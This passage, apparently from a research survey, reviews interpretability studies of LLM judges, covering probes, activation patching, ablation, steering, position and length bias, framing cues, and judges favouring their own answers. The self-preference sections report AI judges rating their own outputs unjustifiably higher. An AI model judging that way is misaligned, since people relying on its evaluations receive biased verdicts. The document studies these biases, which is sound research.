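| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
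| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

Ranking the benchmarks by this score gives almost the same order as ranking them by how far the layer probe beats the single-order verdict (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings). The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95.

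This correlation is hard to interpret because the gains come from probes with the surface features left in. Where length predicts the human label, a probe that decodes length will do well, and the surface-confound score will also rise. The correlation would therefore be high whether judges had useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect or probes simply exploited length. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predict the label 98% of the time, and once Mukherjee and Sitaram removed them, the probe was only 0.086 above its shuffled control.

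Averaging the judge's verdict over both orders raises its mean score across the eight benchmarks in the table from 0.577 to 0.625, while the layer probe scores 0.694. Outside the three benchmarks with the highest surface-confound scores, the probe beats order-averaging by at most about 0.04, and it is slightly worse on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using the probe only when the surface-confound score is about 0.75 or more, and rechecking that threshold in new settings.

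On JudgeBench, probes on 50 judges could hardly recover the correct answer, whereas in the flip study a probe on Qwen3-8B predicted that judge's flips with an AUROC of 0.850. The comparison is rough because the metrics and prompts differ, but it suggests that activations can contain a good deal of information about how stable a verdict is and little about whether it is right.

If misleading surface cues cause the probes' advantage, it should vanish when a judge scores one answer at a time, because no other answer can be longer or come first. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on two sets of human scores for answers in Indian languages and found no advantage for the probes. But the judges' ordinary scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (−0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other), and neither did the probes' scores (0.017 and −0.053). With 80 scores in each set, a correlation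 has a standard error of about 0.11, so none of these results is distinguishable from zero. The probes could have shown no advantage because the judges' outputs already reflected all the relevant information in their activations, or because the activations contained no information related to the human scores.

### Probes for scores and correctness

Other work on single-answer scoring did find that internal information helps. In *Beyond the Surface*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) apply the model's output matrix at every layer, as the logit lens does, and read off the logits for the possible scores. They combine these logits using one weight per layer, convert the result to probabilities, and average the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities. Their method, LAGER, is closer to a weighted read-out than to a strict probe, and it works even without training, when every layer has equal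 weight.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over three benchmarks, is 0.33 for the printed score and 0.49 for the tuned version of LAGER. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their final-layer probabilities, already gives 0.40, so nearly half of the gain doesn't require the inner layers. The gain is smaller when the judge writes its reasons first, with the printed score reaching 0.45 and LAGER 0.48. The written reasoning may bring out some of the same information as the inner layers, or it may fix the score so firmly that the layers have less to add.

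Part of what such methods recover is detail lost when judges give whole-number scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) compared judges' scores with GPT-4's preferences. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored GPT-4's preferred answer higher on 50.1% of pairs and at least as high on 92.6%, so it gave equal scores on about 42%. Activations vary continuously, so a linear probe on the activation at the rating position can separate two answers that both received a 4. Girrbach and colleagues found such probes most useful for judges whose output probabilities were unreliable. For single ratings, the final probabilities, averaged as described above, generally correlated best with the reference scores, so a probe was often unnecessary.

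*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to predict another model's verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 scored solutions to maths and science problems from 1 to 5 on aspects such as logicality and fluency. Probes on the activations of much smaller models, one with only 0.6 billion parameters, then learned to predict those scores, usually from fewer than 100 examples per score level. Li and colleagues report that the probes did far better than prompting the small models for a score. The probes let small models imitate DeepSeek-V3's scoring, including whatever biases it contains. They reveal little about why DeepSeek-V3 gave its scores, because the activations belong to a different model.

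Shaik and colleagues cite work by Radharapu and colleagues (2025) that uses probes on a judge's hidden states to estimate how likely its verdicts are to be correct. These estimates can help a user identify which verdicts to distrust, but they don't show what drove those verdicts.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) return to pairwise human preference in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They append a sentence stating a choice, such as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1", and save the activation at the final token. They do the same with "Choice 2" and subtract one activation from the other, which should cancel most of what the two have in common, including the topic and the text of the answers. After centring the data to remove the general difference between the tokens "1" and "2", they either fit a logistic probe to human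 labels or, without labels, take the direction along which the differences vary most.

This second version finds its direction without human labels, which partly answers the worry that a probe's accuracy comes from the labels. In models from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, it beat prompting for a verdict in all but one case, even though the prompted verdicts were averaged over both orders. On MT-bench, both versions reached an F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall) of about 0.8. With Llama 3.1 70B, the label-free directions from six quite different datasets were similar to one another, apart from their sign, and worked well on datasets they did not come from. Whatever these directions measure, they are less tied to one benchmark than the probes fitted on LLMBar.

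### Why decoding does not show use

These preference and score probes predict human preference or correctness, neither of which can have directly influenced the judge's verdict. Human preference is a fact about the people who labelled the data, and an answer's correctness doesn't depend on the judge. At most, the judge computed something correlated with one of them, and that may have influenced the verdict. When a probe succeeds but the verdict is wrong, the natural interpretation is that the decoded signal had too little influence on the verdict, or none.

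The controls above do not address this limit, because none of them alters the judge. Shaik and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for the limit and claim only that flips are predictable.

Maiya and colleagues did test for use, by removing their probe's direction $v$ from the last token's activation $x$ after every layer:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v.$$

The new vector $x'$ has no component along $v$, so the probe's signal is gone from that token. If the judge relied on that signal, agreement with human labels should have dropped. But F1 on MT-bench changed by at most 0.03 across five models of 2 to 70 billion parameters and both kinds of probe, so these judges performed about as well without the direction that best predicted human preference.

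The judges may still have used the underlying information despite this result. As Maiya and colleagues point out, many directions in a large activation space may separate the preferred answers about equally well, and removing one leaves the others. They also built their probe from activations at a token that already stated a choice, whereas a judge forms its verdict one token earlier. The directions might reflect how the model reacts to a stated choice, which may differ from how it makes one.

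## Changing the activations to see what moves the verdict

In the removal test by Maiya and colleagues, as in similar experiments, researchers edit the activations partway through a run, let the remaining layers continue from the edited values, and record the new verdict. If the edit changes the verdict more than an irrelevant edit of the same size does, that is evidence that the edited activations influence it causally.

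### Three edits to one comparison

Suppose a judge with 32 layers compares two lists of tips on business etiquette, one detailed and one brief. (All the numbers here are invented.) With the detailed list first, the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" is 1.2, and the judge prints "A". With the brief list first, the gap is −0.4 and the judge prints "B", so it prefers the detailed list both times. A judge that favours the detailed list by 0.8 on content and adds 0.4 to whichever list comes first would produce both gaps.

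To patch the comparison, researchers run the swapped order and save the residual stream at the last token after some layer. They then run the original order, replace the residual stream at the same token and layer with the saved vector, and let the later layers run. If they patch after layer 32, the gap must be −0.4, because the output matrix receives exactly what it received in the swapped run. If they patch after layer 4, the gap will probably stay near 1.2, because heads in later layers still attend to the two lists in their original order. As the patch moves from layer 4 to layer 32, the gap crosses zero at some layer and the printed letter becomes "B".

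The letter changed because the patch carried over the information that the detailed list was now in slot B. This change is not a position flip, since the judge picks the detailed list in both orders. As a control, the researchers can patch from a run in which they changed only irrelevant wording, which should leave the verdict at "A".

Ablation can help find where the extra 0.4 for the first slot comes from. The researchers replace one attention head's output with zeros, or with its average over many comparisons, and run both orders again. If the gaps become 1.05 and −0.55, the preference based on content is still 0.8, but the bonus for the first slot has fallen to 0.25. The head therefore accounted for 0.15 of the 0.4. Removing any head disturbs a model somewhat, so the researchers should also remove the same number of randomly chosen heads as a comparison.

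In steering, they add a vector to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose $v$ is the direction a length probe uses, and $\alpha = -3$ lowers the gap from 1.2 to −0.2, which changes the verdict. A large enough vector in almost any direction would change the verdict or make the output unreadable, so the effect needs to be compared with that of random vectors with the same norm.

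The steering strength $\alpha$ should also be compared with the activation's usual range along $v$ in ordinary runs. If the component along $v$ normally stays between −1 and 1, then $\alpha = -3$ puts the judge in a state that no real comparison produces. Steering $z$ in the toy judge described earlier had the same problem.

### Decision depth

Mukherjee and Sitaram made all three kinds of edit on 41 of their judges, the ones they had enough memory to edit. For patching, they used the swapped run of the same comparison, as in the example, and tried ten depths in each judge. They define a judge's decision depth as the shallowest of the ten depths where the patch changes the verdict on more than half of the comparisons. The median decision depth was 58% of the way through the layers, or about layer 19 in a 32-layer judge. The logit lens, which gives a provisional verdict at each layer, first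 matched the final verdict at a median of 91%, or about layer 29.

In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching changed the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the logit lens could read it. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that the middle layers already contain the deciding information, in a form that later layers can use but the output matrix can't yet decode. If so, the logit lens places a judge's decision at too late a layer.

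The other two judges did not reach the majority at any depth. Position bias is a likely reason. A patch after the last layer makes the judge print the letter from the swapped run, but a judge that picks the same slot in both orders would have printed that letter anyway.

The 0.58 is a rough figure because it rests on only 8 to 12 comparisons per judge, and the ten depths are too far apart to locate a particular layer. The patch also edits only the last token, so the depth marks when the result of the comparison has reached that token. The judge may have compared the answers earlier, over the tokens of the second answer. Decision depth also doesn't show whether the verdict was fixed before or after the judge wrote a rationale, since it measures progress through the layers at one token rather than through the text.

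In judges that scored a single answer against a rubric, the verdict became fixed later, at 0.9 to 1.0 of the model's depth. Among the pairwise judges, decision depth had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on the verdict, so a judge whose verdict becomes fixed early is no more likely to contain unused information about the better answer.

### Position heads and the length direction

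Mukherjee and Sitaram next removed the attention heads that ranked highest for position bias, which reduced the position gap by 33–54%. Removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the gap by 51% on others, so their effect is not limited to the questions used to find them. This is good evidence that a small set of heads produces part of the bias.

Between 46% and 67% of the gap remained. Some of it may come from heads that each contribute too little to rank highly, or from later components that compensate when a head is missing. Some may not pass through attention heads at the last step. In a separate analysis of indirect effects, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a larger share ran through MLPs (0.63) than through attention (0.39). The labels could also matter, as they did for Claude-v1, because a judge with a general tendency to print "A" can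 do so without a head that compares positions.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) suggests another reason, based on a smaller problem. It trained transformers on a matching task in which the correct item was equally likely to appear at any position. Whichever position encoding they used, the models still favoured earlier items, and more strongly with more attention layers. When the training data favoured the first and last positions, models with only a causal mask learned the bias towards the first, while models with rotary or sinusoidal position encodings learned both.

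Zheng and colleagues had asked whether position bias comes from training data or from left-to-right processing. Both produced it in these models, although the models were not judges. If the same holds in judges, some of the bias builds up gradually over many layers, and removing a few heads could not eliminate it.

A smaller gap also need not mean far fewer position flips, because near-ties could keep flipping without any steady pull towards one slot.

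Length bias behaved differently. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe for length on each judge's residual stream and removed the direction it found. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, so the judges now slightly favoured shorter answers. Some overshoot is unsurprising, since the direction may have encoded more than length. They give no comparable figure for removing random directions, so this result is weaker than the one for position heads.

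Agreement with human labels stayed the same after the removal, which is odd if length was causing many of the errors. On adversarial LLMBar, the judges score below 50% because they favour the longer answer, so ending that preference should bring them up to at least about 50%. Perhaps the edit removed useful information along with the bias, or the judges began relying on some other surface feature.

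Steering had a larger effect in later layers. The output changed by 0.13 per unit of steering strength at 20% of the model's depth, 0.47 at 50% and 1.70 at 90%. Part of this increase is expected, because a vector added near the end has few layers left to dilute it and acts almost directly on the logits. Steering along the bias directions changed the verdict in about 67% of cases. It is hard to say whether that is a lot without the same figure for random directions at the same strength.

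### Seven framing cues

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied judges that score a single answer from 1 to 10. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, covering subjects from school mathematics to social reasoning, and had six models write the answers. For each of seven cues, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer without changing its factual content. The table gives examples and shows how much each changed the average score given by Llama-3.1-8B, which was 5.84 for the plain answers.

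| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Change, favourable | Change, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Prefix "GPT-4:" | Prefix "GPT-2:" | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Length | A few extra explanatory phrases | A terser wording | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Peer ratings | Note that 96% of reviewers rated it highly | Note that 19% did | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Citations | A plausible-looking reference | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims | +0.02 | −0.79 |
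| Tone | Neutral, scholarly words | Exasperated words | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Revision | Note of careful professional revision | Note that nobody has reviewed this raw AI output | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Author's identity | Note that the author is an LGBTQ+ advocate | Note that the author is a known extremist | −0.19 | −0.94 |

All seven judges lowered their scores for the unfavourable versions, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. The favourable versions raised scores by an average of 0.02 to 0.24, but those averages leave out two cues, peer ratings and author's identity, whose favourable versions lowered Llama's scores. Over all seven cues, Llama's scores rose by an average of only 0.07.

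The size of the drop depended on the subject. The unfavourable peer-rating note lowered an answer's score by 2.46 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and by 1.03 on the medical questions of PubMedQA. Missing citations lowered the score more on PubMedQA (1.25 points) than on CommonsenseQA (0.42).

A judge might have good reason to mark down an answer with unsupported claims, so Xu and colleagues asked people to compare plain and altered answers. On a five-point scale where 3 means equal quality, the average ratings fell between 2.94 and 3.04. But these raters saw both versions and could tell that the content was the same, whereas the judges scored each version alone. A person who read only the version with "citation needed" marks might well have rated it lower.

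The prompt may also have made the cues more important than usual. The paper defines the judge's input as a question and an answer, but the prompt templates it prints have a slot only for the answer. If the judge didn't see the question, it could hardly check whether the answer was relevant, so framing would have more influence.

### Finding a direction and steering along it

Xu and colleagues saved the residual stream of three judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, at the final token of the prompt after every layer. When they plotted these activations in two dimensions, the plain answers formed a tight cluster, and most of the altered answers lay well away from it, whether the cue was favourable or unfavourable. The judges' scores did not follow this pattern. Distance from the cluster therefore seems to reflect the presence of a cue rather than its effect on the score.

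To find a direction linked to the score, the researchers kept only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score at least two points in the expected direction. They subtracted the plain answer's activation from the altered answer's, then computed the mean of these differences, their geometric median (which outliers affect less) and their first principal component (the direction along which they vary most). They also trained three kinds of linear classifier to separate the plain answers from the altered ones furthest from the cluster, and took the direction perpendicular to each classifier's boundary.

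Methods of the same type found nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between the two types was 0.55 to 0.65, which Xu and colleagues treat as convergence on a common axis. That is far above what random vectors would give, but it corresponds to an angle of 50 to 57 degrees, and both types of method drew on cases selected for a large change in score. A single direction also does not capture the whole effect. The first principal component accounted for 39–47% of the variation in the differences, and the first five together accounted for at least 83%.

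They then steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding the direction to the activations of plain answers, which should lower the scores as the cue did, and subtracting it from the activations of altered answers, which should restore the scores. They measured the change with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points each score must move to turn one set of scores into the other. If every score falls by two points, the distance is 2.

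| Cue | Cue written in the text | Strongest steering | Random direction, same strength | Another cue's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer ratings | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Author's identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Length | 0.61 | 1.46 | 0.19 | not reported |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Revision, favourable | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.14 | not reported |

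The fitted directions moved scores about 6 to 11 times as far as random ones. Xu and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude difference, which is accurate only for peer ratings. The difference is still large, and it rules out the idea that changing the activations by the same amount in any direction would have had the same effect. They did not steer the source cue, which is the closest to the author labels in swap tests.

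The Wasserstein distance of 0.38 in the last row is too low unless the test questions differed a good deal from the rest. The distance can't be smaller than the change in the average score, and the favourable revision note raised Llama's average by 0.77 over the full data and by at least 0.41 on every benchmark.

Subtracting the direction only partly restored the original scores. On cases held out from the fitting, it closed 54% of the gap for citations, 51% for peer ratings and 45% for revision. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer without the cue closed 9–15%. That is a weak comparison for peer ratings and revision, where the cue is a note attached to an unchanged answer, because deleting the note would restore the original input and score. Xu and colleagues reply that nobody using a judge in practice would know which text to delete. This is a fair point if the method is meant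 as a defence, but it matters less for a test of causes. The random-direction figures cover only the steering of plain answers, so they don't show how much of the restoration a random push would have achieved.

### Is it the judge's own route?

Xu and colleagues claim that pushing activations along their directions is enough to produce biased scoring. They do not claim to have found how a cue normally lowers the score. The details of the steering give several reasons to keep to the narrower claim.

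For each push, they chose the strength that moved scores furthest while keeping at least 93% of outputs valid and preserving the ranking of the answers at least as well as a written cue did. Steering at these strengths moved scores roughly twice as far as the cues, and still 45–60% further after they searched for more forceful wordings. An edit that lowers scores by 3.43 points when the real note lowers them by 1.66 exaggerates the bias, and the judge may never enter that state on its own.

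A bigger problem is that five of the six strongest results come from steering after the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where only a normalisation step and the output matrix remain. A vector added there changes the logits of the digits almost directly. The directions come from cases where the score moved by two points or more, so they would include the difference between being about to print a 6 and being about to print a 4, whatever caused it. A random vector in thousands of dimensions barely changes those logits, so the steering directions would beat the random-direction control even if they encoded only "print a lower number".

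Xu and colleagues recognise this possibility and tested it by steering with the direction for a different cue. These substitutes had 39–45% of the original direction's effect. They reasonably conclude that the directions have a shared part and a part specific to each cue. The shared part could still represent little more than a lower score. They also tuned the steering strength for the original direction and reused it for the substitutes, which favours the original. A better control would fit a direction to pairs of ordinary answers without cues, in which the second answer deserved a score two points lower. If that direction lowered scores as effectively, there would be little reason to call the others bias directions.

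The results from the middle layers are more convincing. For peer ratings, a push of strength 5.7 at layer 15, about halfway through the model, moved scores by 1.74, compared with 1.66 for the written note, and every output remained a valid score. For citations, a push at the same layer moved scores by 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the real cue. Both edits roughly matched the real cue's effect, and they still passed through sixteen more layers. However, the random-direction figures cover only the strongest setting for each cue.

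Selecting only cases in which the score moved also limits the conclusion, because it leaves out the cases in which the judge saw the same cue and kept its score. Comparing the two groups would help show why the score fell in some cases and not others. If the activations moved just as far along the direction in both groups, something else must have determined whether the score fell. Xu and colleagues defend the selection by comparing it to case-control studies in medicine, arguing that there is no bias to explain if the score did not move. That is sensible when looking for a candidate direction.

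Patching could test more directly whether the cue affects the score through the fitted direction. Researchers could take a run with the cue and replace only the component along that direction with its value from the plain run. If the score returned to its plain-run value, the cue's effect would depend on the change the cue itself makes to that component. Subtraction at a tuned strength is a similar test, but it removes the same amount in every case, regardless of how much the cue added.

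The steering experiments also leave out the rationale. The default prompt tells the judge to output only a single number, so a cue cannot act through written reasons. Xu and colleagues did ask GPT-4.1 for step-by-step reasons in some of their behavioural tests. Under strict grading instructions, the unfavourable cues lowered its average score by 0.35 with reasons and 0.36 without. Under more lenient instructions, the drops were 0.86 and 0.75. Writing reasons first therefore did not protect the judge from the cues. GPT-4.1's activations are not available, so it is unknown whether the cues affected the score through those reasons or independently of them.

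### Predicting degraded scores

Xu and colleagues also used their directions to predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. They measured how far each activation lay along two of the directions at every layer and fitted a logistic regression to those measurements. The regression reached an AUROC of 0.82 on three benchmarks left out of the fitting and 0.85 on new questions from the benchmarks used in it. Leaving out different benchmarks changed the 0.82 by at most about 0.025. A language model given only the text, with no training for the task, reached 0.63.

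A more flexible model, built from decision trees and a wider set of activation features, did better than the simpler predictor on familiar benchmarks (0.93) but worse on unseen ones (0.75). The extra features probably captured details of particular benchmarks, so the simpler predictor is the better choice for new material.

Detecting whether an answer contained an unfavourable cue was much easier, with an AUROC of about 0.97. The gap between 0.97 and 0.82 supports the point about selected cases, that a cue can be clearly detectable in a judge's activations even when the score doesn't fall.

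The predictor had an advantage over the text detector because it was trained on this judge's own failures, while the detector used no information about the judge. Every benchmark used the same seven cues, so only the questions were new. Bad peer ratings lowered Llama's scores by an average of 1.56 points and an exasperated tone by 0.07, so a rule based only on which cue was present could already predict a good share of the drops.

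The score itself is another possible shortcut. In the late layers, the final token's activation largely determines the score the judge is about to print, and degraded cases tend to have low scores. Shaik and colleagues guarded against a similar shortcut by giving their baseline the judge's choice and its final logits. Here, a baseline that uses the printed score and the type of cue would be fairer than an untrained text detector.

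## Signals of authorship inside the judge

Xu and colleagues tested, among other cues, a prefix naming the model that supposedly wrote the answer. Judges also tend to favour their own answers when the prompt names no author. Researchers call this self-preference and have several explanations for it, but few studies have looked for a cause in the judge's activations.

### Three cues, one preference

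A judge that favours its own answers could be relying on a stated label, on recognition of its own text, or on a familiar style. If it relies on recognition, its activations encode that an unlabelled answer is its own, and that information affects the verdict. If it relies on familiarity, it favours text it can easily predict, which usually includes its own, without needing any information about authorship.

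The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ after processing the tokens before it. If every $p_t$ is 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If every $p_t$ is 0.1, it is 10. Lower perplexity means more familiar text.

A judge's own answer, correctly labelled, offers all three cues at once. They make different predictions only when researchers separate them:

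| Test | If the judge relies on a label | If it relies on recognition | If it relies on familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label its own answer as another model's | It stops favouring its own answer | It may still favour its own answer | It still favours its own answer |
| Offer an unlabelled rival answer with equally low perplexity | No preference | It still favours its own answer | No preference |
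| Train or steer it to claim an unlabelled rival answer, leaving the text unchanged | No preference | It favours the rival answer | It still favours its own answer |

These predictions assume that the answers are equally good, because a judge should prefer its own answer when that answer is better. Label swaps cover only the first test.

### Recognition and preference rise together

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found evidence that language models can recognise their own writing. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, without labels, and asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries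 with 73.5% accuracy.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, a model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. This relationship also held when they trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. As a control, they fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and these models showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. This suggests the pattern isn't specific to recognition training, but it also means that training unrelated to authorship can move both scores together.

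Order bias may be part of the reason. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 reversed its preference on 89% of pairs when the summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 did so on 58%. A model that mostly follows position scores about 0.5 on both questions once the two orders are averaged, so any training that weakens this bias allows both scores to move away from 0.5. Order bias wouldn't explain why they move in the same direction.

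Perceived quality could explain the direction. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to claim whichever text they rate more highly. In pairwise tests, the rate at which a model preferred its own text accounted for 61–89% of the variation in how accurately it identified that text, depending on the task. Preference could therefore influence recognition. The same problem applies to *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, in which Mahbub and Feng (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference in cases where self-preference is harmful. In those cases, a judge may claim its own bad answer because it mistakes it for a good one.

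Text quality does not fully explain how models recognize their own writing. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would identify its own text against that of a rival with the same rating from human voters, and the estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations in the main pairwise format. Models did worse in other formats. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), they did poorly when asked whether they had written a text, and naming the candidate authors barely helped.

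### Familiarity, quality and uncertainty

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that familiarity is the underlying cause. They found that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had written it. This is close to the second test in the table. Comparing judges with people helps rule out the possibility that predictable text is simply better. But the finding is a correlation, and another feature of predictable text, such as a conventional structure, could explain the higher ratings.

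Chae and colleagues' experiment with ready-made story constraints offers evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each model's choices followed a recognisable pattern, and a simple classifier identified the selecting model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But the average advantage was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale after the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied.

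They argue that familiarity should have produced a preference here, because each judge should be most familiar with its own selections. This argument is less convincing than the result. They did not measure perplexity, and a model does not necessarily assign lower perplexity to the sentences it tends to choose from a list, so the experiment may have removed familiarity along with style.

Real differences in quality are a simpler explanation for much of what looks like bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference remained, particularly on questions the judge had answered badly.

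A judge that cannot solve a question may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and it will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by accident. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They compared both with the same better answer:

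$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's inferior answer}).$$

On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%, which was 19.3 percentage points higher than the roughly 42.7% it gave other models' wrong answers. Across all the experiments, this comparison reduced the measured self-preference by an average of 89.6%, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

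The results on news summaries are directly relevant to the earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues. On XSUM, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 47.2%, compared with about 70% for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-3.5 showed a similar gap, as did both judges on CNN/DailyMail, so on this measure the judges were biased against their own inferior summaries.

The replacement answers are imperfect matches, because two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so the mismatch is less of a worry for tasks with checkable answers than for summaries. Either recognition or familiarity could explain any excess that remains, since the judge's own answer differs from the replacement in both respects.

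### Authorship in the activations

A model's activations can be used to separate its own text from human writing almost perfectly. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarise 8,192 BBC articles in one or two sentences. They trained a linear probe on each model's activations, averaged over the summary, to distinguish its summaries from the BBC's. Without the article or instructions in the prompt, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model. Perplexity gave an AUROC of only 0.32 to 0.52.

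When the prompt was available, however, perplexity alone reached at least 0.97. A judge normally has the article or question in front of it, so familiarity identifies its own summaries nearly as well as the probe does. A high probe score therefore doesn't show whether the judge recognizes its own writing or only finds the text familiar. The probe may also have learned to detect machine-written text in general, because people wrote all the comparison texts. Ardoin and colleagues did not ask the models to judge quality, so their result shows only that authorship can be decoded, not that it affects verdicts.

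Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, intervened on an authorship signal. They first checked that their model could recognise its own text. With all texts trimmed to the same length, it could still tell its own writing from human writing, but it mostly lost the ability to tell its own from other models'. Its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity (at most 0.16). The base model, without chat training, performed at or near chance.

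To find the signal, the researchers showed the model one text at a time and asked who wrote it, with the options lettered A and B. They varied the wording and balanced which letter meant "me". They kept 290 pairs of one model-written and one human-written text for which the model answered correctly both times. For each pair, they took the activations over the last ten tokens of each text and subtracted the human text's from the model's, then averaged the differences across pairs. They also estimated directions for merely producing "A", "Yes" or "I" and removed them from the result.

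Adding this vector at around layer 16 made the model claim authorship of nearly any text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship. Removing the vector's direction reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, whoever had written the text. Neither removing the direction nor adding the vector at layer 16 affected answers to unrelated two-option questions, so the vector does not simply represent "yes" or "A". Subtracting it had a modest effect on those questions.

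Another experiment added the vector only to the tokens of one text, not at the answer position. This could change the model's answer when it had to say which of two texts it had written. A general tendency to agree could not explain this change, because both options were claims of authorship.

Despite the controls, the vector may mix "I wrote this" with "this is what a good assistant writes". The texts that activated it most strongly were cheerful and conversational, a style that chat training rewards, while those at the opposite end were unpleasant or highly technical. If adding the vector to one answer made a judge prefer that answer, researchers could not be sure that authorship was the reason. Ackerman and Panickssery tested the vector's effect on claims about authorship but not on verdicts about quality.

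The signal also seems weak in ordinary runs. Removing it from the text tokens reduced the model's probability for the correct answer in only 53–58% of trials, compared with the roughly 50% expected if removal had no effect. The large steering effects are therefore little evidence of how much the model normally relies on this direction.

### Steering self-preference on XSUM

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied steering to verdicts on quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 each wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles, and Llama judged which summary was better. Some prompts hid who wrote the summaries, while others labelled them as Llama's own or another model's. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and discarded those in which the verdict depended on the order.

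The study used the majority vote of Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an outside reference, following a method from *Beyond the Surface: Measuring Self-Preference in LLM Judgments* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). When Llama chose its own summary, the self-preference counted as justified if the outside judges also preferred that summary, and unjustified if they preferred GPT-3.5's. In the remaining cases, Llama and the outside judges both chose GPT-3.5's summary.

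They built two kinds of steering vector. The contrastive vector was the difference between the average activations for unbiased and biased choices. The optimised vector was trained by gradient descent so that adding it to the activations made Llama choose GPT-3.5's summary in unjustified cases where Llama strongly favoured its own. They compared both vectors with a written warning about self-preference and with DPO fine-tuning on the outside judges' choices. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. A good correction would change the verdicts in unjustified cases and leave the others alone.

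| Method | Unjustified self-preference | Justified self-preference | Rightly chose GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector, authors labelled | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Contrastive vector, authors hidden | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Written warning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

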